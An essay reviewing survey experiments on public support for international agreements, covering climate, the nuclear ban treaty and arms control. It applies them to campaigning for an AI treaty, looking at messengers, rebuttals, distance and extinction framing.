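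An exit clause lets a country leave an agreement, for example if others break it. This limits the harm of being cheated and so makes restraint less risky. But the climate evidence suggests that voters may not want to carry out the threat to leave, since few Americans wanted to respond to a polluter by polluting more. Trade penalties were at least ten times as popular as that response. They would also address the concern of people like Paul, which an exit clause does not, by making it less attractive to race while the other side holds back.

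The second reason is that conditional pledges may not persuade people abroad. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges by a government raised support for ambitious policy in other countries. A promise from Washington to act if China does may be what an American sceptic most wants to hear, yet do nothing to persuade the Chinese public. An agreement might avoid this problem if each country made a modest cut unconditionally and attached conditions only to the larger steps, although nobody has tested public reaction to this combination for AI.

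Joining an international agreement may itself change domestic opinion. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) describes American experiments in which support for emissions controls was much higher in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though countries set their own non-binding targets under it. A loose AI agreement could similarly build support for stricter rules at home, but it would do less to reassure someone whose only objection is that China would ignore it.

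### Where climate is a poor guide to AI

Cutting emissions unilaterally costs a country money, but it does not make the country vulnerable to its rivals. China gains no military power over the United States by burning more coal. But if advanced AI gives its owner a decisive advantage in war or espionage, a country that limits its AI development unilaterally risks its security. Citizens who would tolerate free riders on climate may not tolerate them on AI.

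Climate change and AI also differ in how much a country gains by acting alone. Each tonne of carbon that a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do. A country that refrains from building a dangerous AI system gets much less protection if another country builds it and loses control. It therefore matters more for AI that every capable country complies, and people who understand this should make their support depend more on what other countries do than Tingley and Tomz's respondents did.

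Cheating on an AI agreement could also do damage sooner than cheating on a climate agreement. A country that exceeds its emissions target adds to a problem that builds up over decades, so other countries have time to argue, impose sanctions and wait for them to work. If a few months of secret training could produce a decisive lead, penalties would come too late, and a promise of trade sanctions would reassure few voters.

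The comparison with climate policy may hold better than it first seems in one respect, because rules on AI also have local benefits. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer note that burning less coal cleans the local air, which gives people a reason to support it whatever other countries do. The Engagious scripts opened with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, and participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. People may still support rules of that kind after learning that China has none. Their support for halting the most powerful systems, where the fear of falling behind is strongest, is more likely to depend on what China does.

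## Who delivers the message, and what opponents' replies do

International organizations face a milder version of the distrust between rival governments. A UN agency that praises its own work may be right, but listeners know it would probably do so even if the work were poor. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to consider who should speak for it and how much support will remain after opponents reply.

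### How a cue changes an opinion

A voter may first hear of a proposed international AI agency when a news report quotes someone praising it. She knows nothing about its board or budget, and studying them would take an evening, so she considers whether the speaker knows how the agency works and would have praised it even if it worked badly. Researchers call a speaker credible when the audience believes that he or she knows the subject and will describe it accurately. The more credible the speaker, the further the voter moves towards the speaker's view.

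Impartiality matters because of her second question. The invented numbers below illustrate how much. In this example, she at first thinks the agency is as likely to work well as badly, and each speaker will either praise or criticize it.

| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if the agency works well | Chance if it works badly | Her belief afterwards that it works well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency praises itself | 95% | 90% | 51% |
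| The agency admits failure | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| An independent group praises it | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| An independent group criticizes it | 30% | 80% | 27% |

Because she started with even odds, her final belief is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two. Self-praise barely changes her belief, since she would expect it whether the agency was run well or badly. The independent group's praise is informative because a badly run agency would seldom receive it. An admission of failure lowers her opinion considerably even if she distrusts the agency, because few organizations admit to failures that didn't happen.

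In domestic politics, people often look for shared goals in a messenger rather than impartiality. A Democrat may follow a partisan Democratic senator because she assumes that the senator wants the same things she does.

### Governments, advocacy groups and organizations themselves

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), political scientists at Stockholm University, have tested these ideas on real organizations. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book *Legitimacy Politics*, brings together the results of several experiments on how political elites influence confidence in international bodies. One of them, from January 2015, covered 9,673 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers asked about the UN, the IMF and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in all three countries, about the EU only in the two European countries, and about the North American Free Trade Agreement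 (NAFTA) only in the United States.

Respondents in the treated groups read a short statement about an international organization and then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. The statement came from a national government, a civil society organization (an advocacy group independent of governments) or the international organization itself. It praised or criticized either how democratic the organization was or how well it solved problems, which made twelve versions in all. A control group gave ratings without reading a statement.

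Dellmuth and Tallberg found that advocacy groups and governments were about equally persuasive. Praise from advocacy groups raised confidence by 0.36 points, about as much as the descriptions of good procedures and performance did in the 2016 experiment on the UN and the IMF. The organizations' praise for themselves had no significant effect. Dellmuth and Tallberg had expected advocacy groups to be the most persuasive, because they are independent of the organizations they judge, and governments to come second, because they help to run these organizations and have interests in what they do.

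The table shows where each speaker's message made a statistically significant difference.

| Speaker | Praise worked for | Criticism worked for |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | UN, IMF, WTO | UN, NAFTA |
| Governments | UN, WTO | WTO, EU |
| The organization itself | None | UN, IMF, WTO, EU |

In the bottom row, as in the invented example, people discounted self-praise but believed self-criticism. The differences between organizations are harder to interpret. Dellmuth and Tallberg think that messages about the EU and NAFTA worked less often because years of public argument had made people's opinions of them harder to change. But only about 2,000 people rated the EU and about 800 rated NAFTA, compared with about 3,000 for each of the others, so the study was also less likely to detect an effect for those two.

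They also conclude that criticism works better than praise, which would give opponents of global governance an easier task than its defenders. Their evidence is thin. Criticism lowered confidence by 0.28 points on an 11-point scale and praise raised it by 0.24, a difference in strength of only 0.04. The researchers' significance test compared people who had read criticism with people who had read praise. The 0.52-point gap between them shows that the two kinds of message moved confidence in opposite directions, but not that criticism had a larger effect. When governments or advocacy groups were speaking, praise had the larger effect. The overall advantage of criticism came from organizations admitting their own faults, and opponents of a new AI agency could not count on the agency to do that.

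Statements about democratic procedure and about performance had practically identical effects. Supporters can therefore choose whichever argument is true of their proposal.

The best messenger depends on the country. In the United States, the government was more persuasive than advocacy groups or the organizations. British respondents were no more receptive to their government than to the organizations, perhaps because only 17% of people in Britain had confidence in the government that year. In Germany, praise did not raise confidence, whoever the speaker was. Across the three countries, criticism from a government lowered confidence only among people who identified with a governing party, and it had more effect on those who trusted their government. Praise from a government raised confidence whatever people thought of that government. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of an agreement,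 since a government's endorsement may also persuade people who voted against that government.

### Cues from political parties

In two further experiments, Dellmuth and Tallberg told Americans and Germans where their main political parties stood on questions about the UN and NATO. Party positions had clearer effects in the United States. The researchers attribute this to polarization, because voters can more easily tell which position belongs to their side when parties are far apart. Germany's two largest parties had governed together for years, and German respondents were less able than Americans to recall the positions they had just read.

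Even in the United States, the significant effects were mainly among Democrats. For NATO, Democrats who identified more strongly with their party were more likely to follow it, but Republicans showed no such pattern. Many Republicans may already have known what their party thought of the UN and learned nothing new from the message, so these results do not establish that they ignore their leaders. The experiments also do not show how Republicans would react to new information, such as a prominent Republican unexpectedly endorsing an international AI agency.

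Sceptics also judge an organization by its purpose. In a conjoint experiment reported in the same book, Republicans had less confidence in organizations that fought poverty or climate change than in ones that kept the peace. Democrats preferred organizations that fought poverty and had less confidence in ones that promoted free trade. In Germany, the effects of an organization's purpose did not depend on party. An American who doubts international bodies might therefore listen more readily to an argument for an AI treaty if it is about peace and security than if it is about global inequality, though the experiment did not include AI as a purpose.

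### Do international messengers reach sceptics?

An experiment on regulating large technology companies directly tested how internationalists and sceptics respond to different speakers. In July 2021, researchers asked 1,200 Americans whether such companies should face stricter rules. Most first read a mock news story in which one of three sources called for action: the UN's expert on the right to privacy, the London-based advocacy group Privacy International, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American regulator. The story presented the problem either as a threat to human rights or as a lack of competition. A control group read no story.

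None of the stories made a significant difference to average support. There was little room for an increase, because 850 of the 1,200 respondents agreed that the companies needed stricter rules. Many people also failed to notice who was speaking or forgot within minutes, so the messenger was unlikely to work as a shortcut to an opinion. Asked afterwards, 68% of those who had read the UN version identified the source, compared with 49% of those who had read about Privacy International.

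The researchers then divided respondents into internationalists and sceptics by their answers to five questions on world affairs, trade, immigration, allies and international institutions. Internationalists supported regulation significantly more than sceptics did after reading a story with an international source, but the two groups did not differ significantly after reading the FTC version. Similarly, Democrats were most supportive after reading a story with an international source, and Republicans after reading the FTC version. The researchers conclude that international bodies persuade mainly people who already favour international cooperation.

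That conclusion is plausible, but internationalists may have supported regulation more to begin with, so their higher support does not show that the message persuaded them more. The smaller gap in the FTC version suggests that the source did matter, but the difference between a significant gap in one version and a non-significant gap in another could be due to chance.

The match between speaker and message may also matter. Average support was highest when the UN expert spoke about human rights, and among the lowest when the FTC or Privacy International made the same argument. These differences could be due to chance, but they make sense, because people expect a UN human rights official to know about human rights, whereas a competition regulator who quotes international treaties sounds out of place.

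If the researchers are right, supporters of an international AI agreement would do better to have a domestic regulator, rather than a UN official, make the case to sceptics. But the rules in this experiment would have applied to American companies under American law, so participants did not have to accept international authority. A familiar messenger might make people more willing to accept regulation without making them more willing to share authority over it with other countries.

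### What criticism did to a popular treaty

All these experiments measured reactions to a single message, with no reply from opponents. Real treaties face organized opposition, and American support for strong international bodies has collapsed before, in the years after 1945. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017, is a recent example of a popular proposal under attack. It forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons, threaten to use them or help others build them. None of the 122 had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's for protection. The US government opposed the treaty and tried to discredit it.

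Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested whether such opposition works. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,219 Americans, who either read no criticism or read one of four messages:

- **Security:** the government did not want to give up weapons that protected the country from other nuclear powers.
- **Institutions:** the government objected that the treaty had weak enforcement and verification.
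- **Norms:** the government warned that the treaty would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.
- **Group:** this message cited no official, and told respondents that people like them opposed the treaty.

The table shows the results that Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) recalculated in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*. The first row shows support without any criticism, and the other rows show the change from that level in percentage points.

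| Message | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Institutions | −19 | −17 | −22 |
| Security | −17 | −8 | −28 |
| Group | −10 | −4 | −18 |
| Norms | −8 | +3 | −20 |

Each of the two most effective messages, on its own, turned a clear majority into a minority of 46% to 48%. Each figure for the whole sample has a margin of error of almost nine points, so these two effects are well established. The norms effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The group effect is significant in the simplest analysis, but after adjusting for respondents' characteristics it shrinks to eight points and is no longer significant.

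Three of the messages came from the US government, but one of them reduced support for the treaty less than half as much as the other two did. People were therefore responding to the arguments as well as to the speaker. Democrats were most receptive to the institutional argument, and Republicans to the security argument.

Although the criticism reduced support for the treaty, it hardly affected people's opposition to nuclear weapons themselves. By contrast, in *Causal beliefs about nuclear deterrence drive nuclear attitudes but not policy preferences*, Vranka, Rosendorf and Smetana (2024) found that challenging Americans' beliefs about whether nuclear weapons keep the peace changed their attitudes to the weapons but not their policy preferences. The two results suggest that an argument mostly affects opinion on the thing it is about. Opponents of an AI treaty could therefore reduce support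 for it by attacking its inspections, even while agreeing that AI is dangerous.

Americans' mixed feelings about nuclear weapons probably made the criticism more effective. In a May 2019 poll described by Defense One (2019), majorities considered nuclear weapons necessary but also wanted to negotiate reductions with Russia and other nuclear powers. Someone who holds both views may support a ban when asked about it alone, then change her answer when a message reminds her of the weapons' purpose. Herzog and colleagues similarly write that Americans may support getting rid of nuclear weapons eventually, but that a majority for doing so immediately is far from assured.

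### How far to trust the result

Daarstad and colleagues reran the original analysis on the same data and found no errors that undermined it. The original analysis had counted independents who lean towards a party as members of that party. Daarstad and colleagues also tried counting them as independents, which raised the number of independents from 222 to 411 but barely changed the estimated effects. This confirms the calculations, but does not show that a new sample of Americans would react in the same way.

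Daarstad and colleagues added the separate figures for men and women. They emphasize that women responded most to the security argument and men to the institutional one, and that the norms argument made men more favourable to the treaty. With only about 120 people of each sex per message, the margin of error for these effects is 12 or 13 points, so the three-point rise among men is no evidence of a change. The finding that criticism affected women more than men is more credible, because it held for all four messages. Women's support was also higher to begin with, so it had further to fall.

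Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) welcome the replication in their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, but defend their treatment of independents, most of whom consistently vote for the party they lean towards. They had not planned to compare men and women, and were surprised that women responded most to the security argument. They also wonder whether the results would be different now that Russia has invaded Ukraine and repeatedly made nuclear threats, which could make a ban seem either more urgent or more naive.

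### Why the same arguments failed in Japan

In the same month, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog ran a parallel experiment with 1,333 people in Japan, whose government had also rejected the treaty (*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2020). Among people shown no criticism of the treaty, 75% wanted Japan to join and 18% did not. Among those shown one of the four opposing messages, support was between 72% and 75%, depending on the message. Even the group message had no significant effect, though it falsely told people that 74% of those who had given similar answers to other questions did not support the treaty.

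With roughly 265 people in each group, the survey would have clearly shown an effect as large as the largest American ones, but it could have missed a loss of a few points. It also began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when many people would have been thinking about the victims.

The researchers attribute the resistance to Japan's history and to the prominence of the issue there. Survivors of the bombings campaign for the treaty, and the country debates nuclear weapons every August, so many respondents may have already heard and rejected the government's arguments. Japanese respondents may instead be harder to persuade in surveys generally. In a separate study, Baron found that they also resisted messages about nuclear energy, while Americans did not. Either way, support for an international AI agreement is probably closer to the American case, since few people anywhere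 have a settled view of one.

### Arms control in NATO countries

Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) describes a survey of 5,002 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, conducted in September and October 2023. Respondents in all five countries said they knew rather little about arms control. They strongly supported nuclear arms control but worried that other countries would cheat. Just after reading a description of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, 94% of the American respondents said it was important for their country's security.

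Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf offer an explanation in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025). According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *New article on public support for arms control*, arms control is so technical that people judge each treaty by a few simple ideas. These might include "the Russians always cheat" or "fewer weapons mean less danger". Experts and politicians can shift opinion by building their messages on those ideas. On this account, a cue needs both a trusted speaker and a link between the treaty and something the listener already believes.

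The three researchers tested their theory with the five-country survey and then with an experiment on elite cues in the United States and the United Kingdom. The project, hosted by Charles University, aimed to study cues from both partisan and non-partisan experts. That comparison matters for AI because sceptics who distrust politicians may still listen to scientists. But the experiment did not include France, Germany or Poland, and party cues have been weaker in Germany than in the United States, so its results may not apply to other NATO countries.

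Opinion during Donald Trump's first term suggests that leaders influence views of a particular treaty more easily than views of arms control in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 90% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats supported negotiating arms control agreements, despite Trump's scepticism of them. But Republicans did follow him on abandoning the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement banning a class of American and Russian missiles. These are polls rather than experiments, and Republicans may have had their own reasons to dislike that treaty.

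Support for the general goal has remained high. In February 2026, the week New START expired, NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reported a poll in which 91% of Americans, including 89% of Trump voters, favoured limits on US and Russian nuclear arsenals. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats, commissioned the poll with another group. The poll doesn't show that a specific new treaty would survive a president's criticism.

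### Two-sided messages

A campaign can try to protect its support by raising its opponents' objections itself. The simplest way is a two-sided message, which presents arguments for and against. For example, a campaign might say that a treaty would slow some useful research but prevent more serious accidents. Admitting a drawback may make the speaker more credible, much as organizations are more believable when they criticize themselves.

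Some pollsters already give respondents both sides of an issue to learn what they think after considering it. The Program for Public Consultation (2019) at the University of Maryland took Americans through a simulated decision on nuclear weapons policy, with the main arguments for and against each option. It did not attribute the arguments to politicians or experts, so that people could not simply follow their party. Supporters and critics of the Trump administration's nuclear policy both reviewed the draft.

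A poll that gives everyone both sides cannot show whether hearing an objection early protects support. For instance, everyone who answered the AI Policy Institute's question on shared international AI standards had read the objection about China. Without a comparison group that had not read it, researchers cannot tell how much the objection reduced support, or whether raising it early would make it less damaging when a politician repeated it later.

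The criminal court experiment comes closer, because only some respondents read both arguments. The opposing argument lowered support by fourteen points, and the supporting argument recovered six of them, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Respondents also read both arguments in one sitting, while in a campaign the attack may come weeks after the original message.

### Warning people in advance

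Advance refutation goes further than a two-sided message. The speaker warns that opponents will make a certain claim, states it in a weak form and explains what is wrong with it. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that prepares the body for a later infection. In theory, people who have already practised answering a claim are less persuaded by its full version.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether warning people about opponents' attacks and refuting them in advance protects support for an international agreement on AI or nuclear weapons. A proper test would need four groups. Two would read an ordinary argument for the treaty, and two would read the same argument with a warning and a refutation. A week later, one group from each pair would read the opponents' attack. If the attack lowered support by 18 points after the ordinary argument but by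 only nine after the version with the warning and refutation, those additions would have protected nine points of support.

Such a test needs a large sample because it compares two differences, each with its own error. When support is near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of people in each group. With 250 people per group, the margin is about 12 points, so the researchers could easily miss a protective effect of nine points. They would need about 475 per group, or 1,900 people in all, to reduce the margin to nine points.

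Japan provides some indirect evidence, since people there had probably heard the case against the ban treaty many times and did not change their views when they heard it again. Familiarity may also explain why messages about the EU and NAFTA had weaker effects. But long public argument also hardens the views of opponents. If an AI treaty became as familiar and divisive as the EU, both its supporters and its sceptics might be less likely to change their minds.

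A warning also has a drawback, because it introduces the objection to people who might never have heard it. The criminal court figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Support was 65% among people who read only the argument for joining and 48% among those who read both. If half the public heard the opponents, a one-sided campaign would end with average support of about 56%. A campaign that raised the objection with everyone would end at 48%, unless its refutation worked better than the ordinary supporting argument did. If everyone would hear the opponents anyway, the one-sided campaign would also end at 48%, so any support added by a refutation would be a gain.

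An AI treaty that restrained large companies and a rival power would almost certainly attract loud opposition, so it makes sense to answer the main objections early. The ban treaty experiment suggests starting with the charge that nobody could verify or enforce the agreement. That charge reduced support the most overall, and Democrats, who might otherwise be a treaty's most reliable supporters, found it the most persuasive. The ban treaty's supporters struggled to answer it because the treaty's verification provisions were weak. The drafters of an AI agreement can still include inspections and penalties, which a domestic regulator or independent expert could explain to sceptics more credibly than the new agency could.

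## Making distant and abstract dangers matter

A trusted messenger and a ready answer to opponents do little to persuade people who think a danger is too remote to worry about. An international AI agreement would impose burdens soon to prevent disasters that may be years away and may never happen. Campaigners often hear that they should make such dangers feel closer, but the influential psychological theory behind this advice has done badly in recent tests.

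### Distance and abstract thinking

Psychological distance is how near or far an event feels in time, space, likelihood or social relation. A flood forecast for one's own street next week is near in all four ways, while a possible AI accident in a foreign laboratory in 2050 is far in all four. According to construal level theory, people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony.

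The theory also predicts effects on behaviour. Someone who pictures an AI disaster only vaguely, as a "risk to humanity", may agree that it matters without feeling any urgency. A message about an AI failure at her local hospital next year should give her a clearer picture and a stronger motive to act.

Calderon and colleagues tested the first step, from distance to abstract thinking, with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In the experiment on time, participants chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each of 19 activities. (For locking a door, these might be "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock".) People who imagined the activities happening next year chose only 0.32 more abstract descriptions, on average, than people who imagined them happening tomorrow. This effect was 0.08 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.92 found in the original 1998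 experiment. Distance in space and likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance at first seemed to make people think less abstractly, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for many abstract descriptions also sounding more flattering.

The older experiments were mostly too small to trust. Half of them had 70 participants or fewer, and a typical one could reliably detect only effects of about 0.68 standard deviations or more. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate when repeated with two and a half times as many people.

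These results do not settle whether campaigners should make dangers seem closer. Calderon and colleagues tested only how abstractly people think, and a danger that seems close could alarm people for another reason. Climate researchers have studied that possibility more directly.

### Does it help to bring climate change closer?

Many guides to climate communication assume that people see climate change as a problem for distant places and later centuries. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, recommends stressing local effects, such as the growing number of very hot days in a town. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little support for this approach.

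The reviewers' first objection is that most people already see climate change as close. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), by the cognitive psychologist Ben Newell, reports that in most of the 27 opinion polls they examined from around the world, majorities thought climate change was happening now and nearby. As early as 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had already begun.

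The reviewers also examined 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change felt, and found very little evidence that this led to more action. People who watched videos about local effects, for instance, had no stronger intentions to help the environment than people who watched videos about faraway ones. In some surveys, people who thought climate change mainly affected distant places were more willing to support action.

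Still, people can see climate change as real and current without feeling personally affected. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) report in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that about 40% of Americans say it has had little or no impact on their own communities and expect little in the next 30 years. They also cite experiments in which people became more concerned, and more supportive of climate policy, after learning how climate change would affect people like themselves. Social closeness to those affected may therefore matter more than how near or how soon the harm is, though the evidence is mixed.

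*“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* offers one reason average effects are so small. In two experiments, people who focused on the distant effects of climate change relied more on their scepticism about it when deciding whether to support action, while people who focused on its near effects relied more on their fear. Making the danger feel closer might therefore win over doubters who are easily frightened but lose believers who are not, leaving average support little changed.

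Climate is an imperfect guide here too, because a message can do little to make a danger feel closer to people who already see it as near. An AI catastrophe may feel remote to most people, which leaves more room for a message to work. But the climate studies also suggest that a vivid local story does not lead to action by itself. Newell prefers to persuade people that they can act and that their actions will work. For an AI treaty, that would mean explaining how inspectors could stop a dangerous project, as well as describing what the project might do.

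### How bad would extinction be?

Some campaigners for AI treaties warn of human extinction, the largest danger anyone can describe. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to show what people find bad about it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted it for surveys. Respondents considered three outcomes:

- **A:** there is no catastrophe.
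- **B:** a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- **C:** a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, A to B or B to C. In a world of 8 billion people, B would kill 6.4 billion, and C would kill the other 1.6 billion as well. Anyone who counts only deaths should find the first difference greater. But humanity could recover from B, while C would also prevent all future generations from existing. Parfit thought this made the second difference greater, and expected most people to disagree.

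They did, and Schubert and colleagues then changed the scenario to find out why. The table shows the share of people who thought the difference between B and C was greater, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% (not significant) |
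| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to focus on the victims. When the victims were zebras, or when nobody died, more respondents thought about the loss of the species. A short reminder that only extinction would rule out a long future roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. In a separate group of people devoted to reducing extinction risk, 24 of the 28 who answered the basic version agreed with him without the reminder.

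The reminder may have worked partly because it hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The version with a happy future also asked respondents to accept something few people believe. In another of the team's surveys, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

Campaigners may not need to win this argument. A person who thinks that killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone has ample reason to want to prevent both. Parfit's view matters more when governments must choose between reducing the risk of extinction and that of smaller disasters.

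### Stronger beliefs, unchanged priorities

A follow-up study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), examined how people weigh extinction against everyday concerns. In a survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The first survey item was easy to agree with because it mentioned no competing priority.

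Respondents did not think extinction was especially unlikely. The median American put the probability of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%, although that difference could be due to chance. The median American said the probability would have to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these judgments in two experiments with Americans. In the first, half of the 1,000 participants began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The researchers meant this to make them realise how much worse extinction would be, and it lowered the median chance they required from 20% to 9.5%. Yet these participants gave preventing extinction no clearly higher priority over issues such as healthcare. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour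 the current issue) to 3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), they averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 in the control group.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Under this rule, an unlikely disaster can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. Their priorities stayed the same, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

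The researchers suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed. But the control group's average was 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, a gap far larger than any effect of the messages. The two samples came from the same website two months apart. Perhaps the preceding questions put people in a different frame of mind, in which case their priorities are less fixed than they seem.

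Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter can dread extinction and still choose a candidate based on hospital policy. To affect elections, a campaign for an AI treaty would have to change which issues people put first, and neither experiment did that.

### Future generations and the wish to leave a legacy

When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the most strongly endorsed reasons included a duty to protect future generations, the loss of human progress, and the pain of those who died. Concern for future generations resembles an appeal to humanity, since it asks people to make sacrifices for strangers. The wish to leave a legacy is more personal because it concerns what someone will have contributed in her own life and how her descendants will remember her.

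Sinclair and colleagues cite earlier studies in which thinking about their legacy made climate change feel closer to people and motivated them to act. In a version of this exercise that they describe, 391 Americans each wrote a letter to a child they were close to, for the child to read as an adult. They wrote about their hopes and what they were doing to ensure that the child would inherit a habitable planet. The letter links a distant future to someone the writer already loves, so it doesn't rely on concern for unborn strangers.

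Legacy appeals could be useful with sceptics of international authority. Harm to foreigners may not sway nationalists, but a legacy appeal lets them support an AI agreement for the future of their own families and country. However, it gives them no reason to prefer an agreement to strict national rules, and nobody appears to have tested whether legacy appeals build support for either.

The climate research also measured undemanding outcomes. Sinclair and colleagues asked about intentions to eat vegan meals, donate, volunteer or share news and petitions. Success with one outcome may not carry over to another. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes an earlier comparison of 11 messages and exercises among 59,508 people in 63 countries. According to Sinclair and colleagues' summary, the effects were small, none of the 11 increased climate action, and some that encouraged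 people to share information reduced action.

### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Campaigners for AI regulation disagree about whether to mention extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of prominent warnings have failed to mobilize the public. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers infer all three from research on other topics and acknowledge that no direct experiments on AI messages support them.

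Their own evidence comes from a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

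The simplest score in such a test is the number of times people picked a message as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the order of the top and bottom themes is probably reliable for these 18 messages. The implications for a campaign are less clear. Respondents chose one best and one worst message from each set, so the scores add up to zero and some theme must come last, even if all six are persuasive. The study had no control group and did not ask about policy. It also relied on respondents to judge what would move them to act, which people often get wrong. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply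 about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. A different warning about extinction might have done better.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. They also describe a catastrophe, but a familiar one, so perhaps people respond less to a disaster's size than to whether they can picture it. Their appeal may be the survey's most useful result for a campaign aimed at Americans sceptical of international bodies, because weapons are already a subject of treaties.

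Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require safety tests and independent audits, which inspectors could later use to look for more dangerous abilities. The researchers admit that legislators could stop at age limits for chatbots.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

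Other critics object to warnings of extinction because they do attract attention. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics worry that a public preoccupied with rogue machines will overlook biased algorithms and deepfakes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with short summaries, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then judged how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how serious it would be.

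The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and by 0.25 in June. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Whether or not they had read the headlines, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In May 2024, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger June experiment found no such drop, so chance is a likely explanation. But June wasn't an exact repeat, because half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American.

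Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals who had just read a few headlines. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in parliaments, newsrooms and research budgets, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats that as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the talk.

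Trippenbach and colleagues' results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A warning about extinction can make people take the danger more seriously without reducing their other worries, and still be a poor way to get them to sign a petition. A campaign could therefore open with jobs or children and mention extinction later, with little risk of displacing the first concern.

### From concern to support for a treaty

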